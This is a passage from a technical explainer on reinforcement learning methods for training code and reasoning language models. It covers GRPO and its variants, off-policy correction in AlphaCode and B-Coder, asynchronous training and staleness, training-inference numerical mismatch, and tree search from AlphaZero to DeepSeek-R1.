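Every token in the attempt gets this advantage. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipping, with the KL penalty added separately instead of inside the reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|W_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}})$$

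Here $|W_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for its token $t$.

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times. Two programs pass all the tests and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing programs, including any useless lines, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, including any correct lines.

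RLOO would give the same programs +0.86 and −0.29. These values are 8/7 times the difference between each reward and the group mean, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In *DeepSeekMath*'s own experiments, clipping also had no effect, because each batch was used for only one update. The current policy was still the one that had collected the data, so every ratio was 1. The update was therefore REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaled reward and a KL penalty.

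Those experiments used 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its much larger flagship model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

GRPO would not have solved the early code models' problems. A group average is a steadier baseline than the score of CodeRL's single greedy program, but most groups of programs sampled from those models would have contained only failures, which provide no training signal.

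### Faults in GRPO and their repairs

Two of GRPO's divisions have side effects. The factor $1/|W_i|$ spreads an attempt's advantage over its tokens. In the example above, a failing program of 500 tokens receives a penalty of about 0.0012 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. Training therefore penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so the model's wrong answers can grow longer. Among correct answers, training favours short ones.

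Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. If four of eight attempts pass, the advantages are +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure. If only one passes, they are +2.65 and −0.38. The total size of the advantages in the second group is then 66% of that in the first, compared with 44% without the division. Problems that the model almost always solves gain weight in the same way. More weight on a rare success may help the model learn a hard problem, but it is harmful if the one passing program is wrong and passed only because the tests were weak.

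A 2025 revision called Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. ByteDance's DAPO, which introduced dynamic sampling, instead raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Over many updates, this holds back unusual choices, and the model's attempts become more alike.

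Two further methods, GSPO and CISPO, handle the ratio differently. GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token, although the reward applies to the whole answer. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the entire answer. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, goes back to REINFORCE and multiplies each token's update by its ratio, up to a maximum. Tokens that PPO's clipping would remove from the update still count in CISPO.

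### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Most of these methods appeared with experiments in which they beat their predecessors, each on its own models and data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared them under the same conditions, mainly by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The study, most of it done at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers fitted a curve to each run:

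$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of held-out problems the model solves after using compute $C$. $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. The model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $R_{\max}$ when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. The curve distinguishes methods that learn faster from methods that end up better. A single score after a short run can't do this, and some methods that led early had lower ceilings.

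In the first round of tests, GSPO and CISPO both reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. Replacing the group's standard deviation with the whole batch's, or leaving it out as in Dr. GRPO, made little difference. Varying the group size from 8 to 32 attempts also made little difference, as long as the total number of attempts stayed the same.

One of the largest improvements came from reducing a numerical error, without changing the formula. Training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. This makes the ratio $\rho$ wrong even when the model hasn't changed. Computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with a difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs of one recipe.

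Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Going back to DAPO's loss gave a similar ceiling but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs had the same midpoint, then at twice that compute ScaleRL would have made about 80% of its total gain and the DAPO version about 77%. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once CISPO was in place, though it still helped a larger one. So a loss that looks much better in one system may mainly be protecting it from a numerical fault that another system doesn't have.

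Other choices affected the ceiling more. Longer answers and larger batches both raised it, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A curve the researchers fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest.

The evidence for code is thinner. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and found that both scores followed predictable curves, but they didn't compare algorithms in that setting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts from such curves were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable for coding and planning, where training was noisier. It also reports that scores usually level off only with more compute than most researchers ever have. Those researchers would have to infer a method's ceiling from the earlier part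 of the curve, where it is hardest to estimate, and the noise makes this harder still for code.

### The dispute over critics

Most current reinforcement learning for reasoning models, including DeepSeek's GRPO and Meta's ScaleRL, doesn't use a critic. A critic takes up memory and adds settings to tune, and on mathematics, critics hardly distinguished good steps from bad ones.

ByteDance left the critic out of DAPO but reported gains from bringing one back in a later system, VAPO (2025). Schulman, who helped develop the standard way of using critics, has said he expects them to return.

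VinePPO partly supports both sides. Its measurements are the most direct evidence that ordinary critics estimate the value of partial answers poorly, but its results also show that training with accurate estimates works better than spreading credit evenly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a network can learn to make accurate estimates with a reasonable amount of compute.

The choice between a group baseline and a critic may depend on how long an attempt takes. A group baseline needs several attempts at every problem, which takes little time and compute when each is a short program but much more when each involves hours of work in a code repository. In a long attempt, a single reward also has to cover far more decisions. A good critic could assess one attempt without comparing it with others and identify the decision that made it fail. But the critic would also have to judge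 more unfamiliar situations in a long attempt, and in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, its errors were already growing towards the end of a mathematics solution.

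## Learning from programs the current model did not write

PPO and GRPO learn from programs that the current model, or a version a few updates older, has just written. Producing these programs is slow because a language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, whereas a training update can process all the tokens of a finished program at once. But people have already written millions of programs. CodeContests, the dataset DeepMind assembled for AlphaCode, has about 920 human submissions for each of its 13,328 training problems, or roughly 12 million in all, each labeled correct or incorrect.

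Off-policy learning uses programs that the current model did not write. They can come from a fixed collection or, in a large parallel training system, from a slightly older version of the model. In both cases, the policy gradient formula needs a correction.

### How importance ratios multiply

The policy gradient is an average over programs drawn from the current model $p_\theta$. If another policy $q$ wrote the programs, the average counts $q$'s favourites too often. The standard correction multiplies each program's contribution by its importance ratio:

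$$\frac{p_\theta(W \mid D)}{q(W \mid D)} = \prod_t \frac{p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)}{q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)}$$

A program therefore counts twice if the current model is twice as likely as $q$ to write it. This weighting makes the gradient correct on average, but the product can vary enormously.

Suppose an old model wrote programs of 500 tokens, choosing each time between two equally likely tokens, and training has since changed the probabilities to 55% and 45%. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.1 or 0.9 for each token, and a program's weight is the product of its ratios. A program with 250 tokens of each kind has a weight of 1.1²⁵⁰ × 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A program with 275 of the tokens that became more likely and 225 of the others has a weight of about 12, or 150 times as much. The average weight is still 1, but a few programs account for most of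 the total weight.

The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted programs that would give an equally steady average. Here, a thousand old programs give an average about as steady as seven new ones would. If the probabilities had moved to 60% and 40%, matching one new program would take more than 300 million old ones.

PPO avoids the product by using each token's ratio separately and clipping it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a ratio of this kind corrects only the choice of the next token. The update ignores how likely the current model is to write the text before that token. Researchers therefore must choose between a very noisy update and a somewhat biased one, and the bias grows as the data gets older.

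The ratio can't be computed for human programs, because nobody knows $q$, the probability that a contestant would write a particular program.

### AlphaCode's training on human submissions

DeepMind pretrained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then trained it on the submissions in CodeContests. AlphaCode never received a reward for a program it wrote during this training, but DeepMind used two ideas from reinforcement learning to help it learn more from the human-written programs.

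Ordinary imitation was a poor fit because contestants solve the same problem with many different algorithms and styles. Next-token prediction pushes a model to give some probability to all of them, while a contest requires only one that works. DeepMind therefore used a version of GOLD, a method from *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) that treats human text as off-policy data. According to *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023), GOLD replaces the product of ratios with a single token's ratio and assumes that the unknown probabilities are uniform. That leaves the model's own probability as the weight:

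$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_t p_\theta(w_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t)$$

For brevity, the formula omits the problem and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.81 under the current model gets 81 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01. The model therefore learns mostly from solutions close to what it would write anyway and largely ignores the rest. To keep training stable, DeepMind used the square root of the probability and never let the weight fall below 0.05, so these two tokens would have weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

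GOLD's disadvantage is that its output is less varied. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* found that GOLD produced the most repetitive and least diverse text of the methods compared. AlphaCode needed variety because it sampled up to a million programs per problem. For this, DeepMind had it write half of them in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.

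DeepMind also trained AlphaCode on incorrect submissions, which make up almost two thirds of the collection. During training, a line above each problem labeled the solution that followed as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode wrote its own programs, this label was always set to correct. A small additional network learned during training to predict whether a solution was correct, but AlphaCode did not use its predictions when writing programs.

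*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports what each idea added. The table shows the share of 117 validation problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved when it could submit ten programs selected from a larger sample:

| Training | Ten from 1,000 | Ten from 100,000 | Ten from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without either idea | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Add the correctness label and prediction | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
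| Add GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |

The two ideas together nearly doubled the score with a thousand samples. They added less than two points with a million, and the confidence intervals for each separate step overlap. Both ideas make a good program more likely on any one attempt, which matters less when the model has a million attempts.

### Asking for a high score

The correctness label has a close counterpart in games and robotics. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network similar to GPT on recorded attempts at Atari games and other tasks, aiming to avoid both value functions and policy gradients. The network receives each attempt as a sequence of three repeating items: the reward still to come, the situation and the action. It learns to predict the actions, as in ordinary imitation.

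To get good play from the trained network, the user asks for a high total reward. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes how this target falls as the agent collects rewards. If the target is 10 points and the agent scores 3, the next target is 7. On Atari, simulated control tasks and a puzzle about finding a key, the Decision Transformer did at least as well as the leading methods for learning from fixed data.

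The reward for a program comes only at the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every token and one label at the top is enough. AlphaCode's labeling method is therefore a Decision Transformer with only two possible scores, although DeepMind cited its own StarCraft program, AlphaStar, as a precedent.

However, a label for the whole program does not distinguish its correct parts from its incorrect ones. If a program reads its input correctly and then uses the wrong algorithm, the model learns both parts as examples of incorrect code. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) argue that methods of this type cannot combine the good parts of different attempts, so they use Q-learning, which can.

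### Q-learning with tens of thousands of actions

Q-learning trains a network to predict $Q(s, a)$, the reward that will follow if the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then makes the best possible choices. After each recorded step, training moves the prediction towards the reward received plus the best prediction for the next step:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

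The target does not depend on who chose $a_t$, so human programs and old samples can serve as training data without an importance ratio. In 2013, DeepMind combined this rule with a deep network that learned to play Atari games from stored experience.

An Atari player has at most 18 actions, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the highest predicted value unreliable. If every action is really worth 0 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 18 predictions will average about 0.18, and the highest of 32,000 about 0.41. The network then trains on these inflated values. In a game, the agent would discover the mistake by trying the overrated action, but training on fixed data gives it no chance to do so.

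The late reward makes this harder. For every token except the last, $r_t$ is zero and the target is just another prediction. In a program of 500 tokens, the test result has to pass back through hundreds of predictions to reach the first line, and errors can build up on the way.

Snell and colleagues' method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), approximates the maximum using only tokens that occur in the data. A second output, $V$, learns a value near the top of the range of $Q$ for those tokens, because the loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose two continuations are equally common, one with a value of 0 and the other 1. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, $V$ settles at 0.9 instead of the average, 0.5. $V$ then replaces the maximum in the training target. An additional loss lowers the predictions for tokens that do not occur in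 the data.

ILQL doesn't retrain the text-writing model with these values. It takes a model $\pi_\beta$ that has learned by imitation and adjusts its token probabilities as it writes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

Suppose the imitator gives one token 60% and another 40%, and $Q - V$ is −0.3 for the first and +0.2 for the second. With $\beta = 4$, the second token's probability rises to 83%.

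Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with small GPT-2 models on the word game Wordle, on dialogue and on online comments, but not on code. In one experiment, a model trained with ILQL on both toxic and harmless comments wrote fewer toxic comments than a model trained to imitate only the harmless ones. This is encouraging for code, where most available attempts are wrong, but the result may not carry over because programs are much longer than comments.

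### What B-Coder measured

In *B-Coder*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied Q-learning to program generation. They argued that it suited code because tests make rewards easy to compute and there are many programs to learn from, both written by people and sampled earlier from models. The policy-gradient systems of the time had trouble using such programs. For example, Shojaee and colleagues had noticed that adding more old samples could make PPOCoder worse.

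When Yu and colleagues tried an established form of Q-learning on APPS, its performance fell steadily, even on the training problems. They made two main changes. The first was to start the Q-function from the released CodeRL model, which could already write programs. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the same conversion can turn Q-values into a policy. Yu and colleagues therefore used CodeRL's scores, suitably scaled, as the initial differences in value between tokens, so their model, B-Coder, began training with the same token probabilities as CodeRL.

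B-Coder also changes the training target to the Q-value of the next token with the highest probability under the starting model, instead of the highest Q-value at that step. Its predictions therefore estimate how well the program would do if the starting model finished it, which is a more modest goal than finding the best possible ending. This change also avoids selecting tokens because their Q-values are overestimated.

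B-Coder used CodeRL's four returns with no further reward design. Its published scores on APPS, without the example tests, compare as follows:

| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | 2.20% | 3.10% | 17.78% |
| PPOCoder | 1.74% | 3.56% | 17.77% |
| RLTF | 1.45% | 3.78% | 19.92% |
| B-Coder | 2.30% | 3.80% | 18.12% |

The comparison favours B-Coder because its pass@1 is the score of one program selected from 256, while the other systems had no such selection. B-Coder ranks the 256 programs with a reward estimate derived from its own Q-function. When Yu and colleagues used this estimate to rank programs written by CodeRL, CodeRL's pass@1 rose by 0.75 points, from 1.29% to 2.04%. With both systems' programs ranked this way, B-Coder led by about 0.26 points, or 13 problems out of 5,000.

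The value estimates were therefore more useful for choosing programs than for writing them. On MBPP, ranking programs by these estimates improved B-Coder's pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.1%. Ranking doesn't require running tests, so it helps when a user describes a task but supplies none. The results don't show that a large stock of old programs makes Q-learning better than policy gradients, which was the original argument for using it. Yu and colleagues concluded that the best way to use such programs was still under-explored. Nair later concluded that few people today use the results of value-based research in robotics. This also applies to the language models of 2026, most of which learn from their own recent attempts.

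### Stale games in Dota 2

Even recent attempts are slightly off-policy if generation and training run at the same time. OpenAI faced this problem with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A training game could take up to two hours, so if the system had waited for entire games played by the latest network, it could have updated the network only once every two hours.

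In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues ran the games on CPUs, used one group of GPUs to choose the actions, and used another group to train the network with PPO. The training GPUs published a new version of the network every 32 gradient steps, and the GPUs that chose the actions regularly fetched the latest version.

At first, the game machines sent their data only after a game ended. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent a short stretch of play about once a minute.

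Berner and colleagues also measured how old data affected learning, using smaller runs that covered about the first week of training. They defined staleness as the number of versions between the network that played and the network being trained. A staleness of about eight, only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the network from learning to play competently. OpenAI therefore aimed for a staleness of at most one and used each piece about once.

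These results are evidence against storing and reusing a model's old programs, at least with PPO. But Dota 2 was an extreme case, because the network started untrained and its play changed quickly early in training.

### IMPALA's correction

DeepMind's IMPALA, from 2018, also separates the machines that act from the machines that learn, but it corrects for the delay. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, train a critic on a target that resembles generalized advantage estimation. As before, $\delta_t$ is the change in outlook after action $t$:

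$$v_t = V(s_t) + \rho_t\delta_t + c_t\,\rho_{t+1}\delta_{t+1} + c_t c_{t+1}\,\rho_{t+2}\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Both $\rho_t$ and $c_t$ are the importance ratio for action $t$, cut off at a maximum. (The full formula also discounts later rewards.) The cut-off on $c$ stops the products from exploding. It affects how fast the critic learns but not what it finally learns. The cut-off on $\rho$ introduces a bias, because the critic learns to evaluate a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

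IMPALA processed 250,000 game frames per second, over 30 times as many as an earlier method running on a single machine. It also needed less data to learn than distributed versions of that method.

This correction would work poorly on long programs. In the earlier program with 250 ratios of 1.1 and 250 of 0.9, cutting every ratio off at 1 would shrink the product to 0.9²⁵⁰, less than one in a hundred billion. The test result at the end would then have almost no direct influence on the value of the first token, which would depend on the critic's predictions in between. GRPO has no critic, so most language-model systems use IMPALA's division of labour and its truncated ratios, but apply the ratios to each token separately.

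### Writing, testing and learning at the same time

In training for code, some GPUs run the model to generate programs, CPUs run the programs against their tests, and other GPUs compute the updates. In a synchronous system, training starts only when the longest attempt in the batch is finished. The conference slides for *AReaL* give the example of a batch in which one attempt takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. A GPU that finishes its share after ten minutes is then idle for the remaining 110 minutes.

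*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, removed the wait. Three quarters of its GPUs generate attempts continuously, and the rest update the model whenever a full batch is ready. When new parameters arrive, the generators pause partway through their attempts, load the parameters and continue, so different versions of the model may have written parts of the same program. The system trains on each attempt once.

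The table compares AReaL with a synchronous version of the same software on LiveCodeBench. Training began with models that had already learned through imitation how to reason.

| Model | Before training | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 53.4% | 56.7% in 48.8 hours | 58.1% in 21.9 hours |
| 32 billion parameters | 57.4% | 61.2% in 51.1 hours | 61.0% in 31.1 hours |

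The asynchronous runs took 45% and 61% as long as the synchronous ones, and their final scores differed only slightly. The largest speed-up that Fu and colleagues report, 2.77 times, was for a small model trained on mathematics.

Fu and colleagues limited the age of the data by not starting new attempts when the generators were too far ahead of training. They also changed PPO's clipping. Ordinary PPO clips changes relative to the model that wrote the data, so old data holds the current model close to an outdated, weaker version. They instead used a variant that Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed in 2022 and tested on games. It clips changes relative to the model just before the present update and uses an importance ratio to correct for the age of the data.

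Fu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The scores are for AIME 2024, and the limit is the largest staleness allowed:

| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| None | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With the modified rule, a limit of eight lowered the score by only about one point. Raising the limit from zero to two nearly tripled the number of tokens the system processed per second, and raising it further added little. Ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of four than with no limit, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

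A pretrained model probably tolerates older data than the Dota 2 network did because each update changes it less. The number of versions is also only a rough measure of the data's age, since OpenAI Five's versions were 32 gradient steps apart. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied how many updates passed before the generators received new parameters. The largest safe learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was roughly inversely proportional to that number. If the generators wait four times as many updates, the learning rate must be about a quarter as large. With a smaller reduction, training may look stable in a short run and still collapse later.

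### Slow attempts and hard problems

Asynchronous training also changes which attempts reach the model first. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained this way, warns that short attempts finish first. Training on attempts in order of arrival would leave too few long answers in the early batches, and the model could learn a false connection between length and reward. The model's developers therefore accounted for length when assembling batches.

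The same effect can make old data look worse than it is. In *DORA* (2026), attempts that were one version old solved 55.6% of their problems, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. But hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when new parameters arrive. When the researchers compared attempts at equally difficult problems, the gap disappeared. This shows that the older attempts were no worse, but it doesn't show that the model learns equally well from them.

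An attempt also ages after it is finished if it has to wait for the training machines. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) counts this waiting time separately and rejects some finished attempts before training, depending on their age and on how many others are waiting. The resulting system reached its best score in 2 hours and 54 minutes, sooner than the synchronous and asynchronous systems it was compared with. But strict limits on age leave the system little room to work around the longest attempts, as *ReFlow* (2026) explains.

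### Same parameters, different probabilities

Even a system that always waits for the newest parameters may train off-policy, because of the numerical error that Khatri and colleagues reduced. The software that generates tokens and the software that computes gradients do the same arithmetic in a different order and sometimes with different precision. Computers round after each operation, so the order can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Such differences add up across a large network, and the two pieces of software give the same token different probabilities.

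*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites measurements in which sudden increases in this difference contributed to the collapse of GRPO training. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), PPO's ordinary clipping cannot fix the problem.

An importance ratio can correct the gradient, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that training still finds parameters that are good for the gradient software, and these may work less well on the generating software, where users run the model. The paper proposes using FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more finely than the usual BF16, so that the two programs agree more closely.

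In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated the effect of numerical differences from the effect of old parameters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 updates on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. In one condition, the generating software stored its numbers in only 8 bits. In another, it used the original parameters throughout.

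They compared two corrections. The first is a truncated importance ratio for each token. The second, score centering, addresses a side effect of baselines. A constant reward has no effect on average only if the current model chooses the tokens. When they come from slightly different probabilities, even a constant reward moves the model, and score centering subtracts this unwanted push. The accuracy on new puzzles was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after ordinary on-policy training. The other results were:

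| Correction | 8-bit generator | Generator with old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The numerical error stays about the same size during training, so subtracting its effect is enough. Old parameters are harder to correct for because a biased update moves the model further from the generator, which makes the next update more biased. Even with both corrections, the model achieved only about 60% of the gain from on-policy training.

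Li and colleagues therefore also tried updating the generator's parameters whenever the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone had not prevented.

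## Search, imitation of one's best attempts, and self-play

PPO and GRPO train a model on the attempts it usually makes. Another approach uses extra computation to find better attempts, then trains the model on those. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi without training on any human games.

### AlphaZero's loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a loop with four steps:

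1. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move and predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position. It follows many lines of play, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good predictions so far, and that it has tried less often.
3. AlphaZero plays one of the moves that the search visited most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
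4. Training adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the real result.

The updated network then plays the next games. Its loss has one term for each half of step 4:

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $v$ is the predicted result, $z$ is the real one, $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The full formula also penalises large parameters. The second term is the ordinary imitation loss, except that the network imitates the search instead of a human expert.

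Suppose the network assigns three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds a strong reply by the opponent to the first move and spends 70% of its visits on the second. Training then raises the probability the network assigns to the second move. The next search starts from these better probabilities, so it can find still better moves.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its neural network to focus on the most promising moves.

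The loop combines search, imitation and self-play. Researchers have mostly applied these to code one at a time.

### Tree search over tokens

A program can grow in a search tree just as a game does, with tokens as the moves. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added such a search to existing code models without training them further. Each point in the tree is the problem statement plus an unfinished program. The search repeats the following steps:

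- It walks down the tree, favouring tokens that the model considers likely, that have led to good programs, or that it has rarely tried.
- At the end of the path, it adds the model's three most likely next tokens as new branches.
- The model completes the program from that point, and the computer runs it on the public tests.
- Every token on the path receives the share of tests passed, if this beats its previous best.

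AlphaZero's search scores each move by averaging the value predictions for the positions it explores after that move. In a search for code, it makes sense to keep the maximum instead, because one good program is enough and no opponent can prevent the model from reaching it.

Suppose that after `range(n`, the model closes the bracket 80% of the time and writes ` + 1)` 15% of the time, and only the longer version is right. Ordinary sampling takes the right branch about once in seven attempts. If the search tries both, and the completed programs pass 20% of the tests with the shorter version and 60% with the longer one, it will use more of its later rounds on the longer version, looking for the remaining mistakes.

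Zhang and colleagues compared this with beam search, which ignores the tests, and with sampling complete programs and keeping the one that passes the most public tests. Each method could have the model write at most 256 programs. The table shows the share of problems on which the chosen program passed all the private tests:

| Model and method | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
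|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, beam search | 5.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, sampling and filtering | 13.8% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-2, tree search | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-Neo, beam search | 6.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Neo, sampling and filtering | 15.5% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-Neo, tree search | 15.5% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Most of the improvement over beam search came from using the tests. Tree search added little to simple filtering, and with GPT-2 it did slightly worse on introductory problems. Of the 165 CodeContests problems, it solved two more than filtering did when using GPT-2 and one more when using GPT-Neo. Its programs consistently passed a larger share of the individual tests, which is what the search was designed to maximize. The APPS experiments were also generous in letting the search use half of each problem's tests, many more than a contest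 statement usually includes.

The search was small for the size of the tree. With three branches at every token, 256 rounds can cover every combination of the first five tokens but not of the first six. The search therefore relied heavily on the model's probabilities to choose which branches to explore. It also repeated a lot of work, so storing earlier results cut the time for 100 problems from 2,206 to 1,312 seconds.

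Later systems branch over larger pieces, so the tree can be much smaller. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes CodeTree, which branches over strategies, then complete solutions, then refinements, and DARS, which opens new branches at important decisions once it has the results of running the code. The main experiments in *ReMCTS* (2026) use eight rounds of search, a branch factor of five and a maximum depth of eight.

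### AlphaDev and short programs

Tree search has found new algorithms when the programs were short. DeepMind's AlphaDev wrote sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. It chose one instruction at a time, without a language model to suggest likely ones. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it had found a faster way to sort, and Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) published the work in *Nature* as *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*.

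*AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that AlphaDev, which reused AlphaZero's training method and network design, cut the time to sort four integers from 5.43 to 1.96 nanoseconds and the time to sort five from 6.79 to 1.98. The improvement was smaller for longer lists, at about 10% for 16 integers and 1% for 262,144.

Sorting a few numbers suits this approach unusually well. The routine needs few instructions, so the tree stays shallow. Four different numbers can be ordered in only 24 ways, so tests can cover them all. The task also never changes, whereas a code model has to work out from each new problem description what the program should do.

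### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce AlphaZero's loop of search and imitation with a language model. The language model marked each step of its reasoning with a tag, and a tree search explored different steps, guided by a value model, or critic. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

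DeepSeek gives two reasons for dropping tree search. First, token generation has an exponentially larger search space than chess. DeepSeek limited how far each node in the tree could be extended, but this could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. Second, the quality of the results depended on the value model, which guided every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge small steps. AlphaGo had improved by making its value model steadily better, which DeepSeek could not reproduce.

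The size of the search space probably doesn't fully explain the failure. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives chess about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹, and AlphaZero mastered both with the same algorithm. With only three options for each token, as in Zhang and colleagues' search, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 tokens, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is roughly the number of chess positions. Real programs and reasoning are often much longer. AlphaZero could handle spaces this large because its network learned which positions were promising, but PPO's critic did poorly at this in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests on mathematics.

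DeepSeek's researchers state that their failure doesn't show that the method can't work. They found that tree search could improve answers when it used a value model trained in advance, but they had difficulty making the model improve repeatedly through its own search. Tree search also requires a lot of computation because each answer takes many simulations, as *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) points out.

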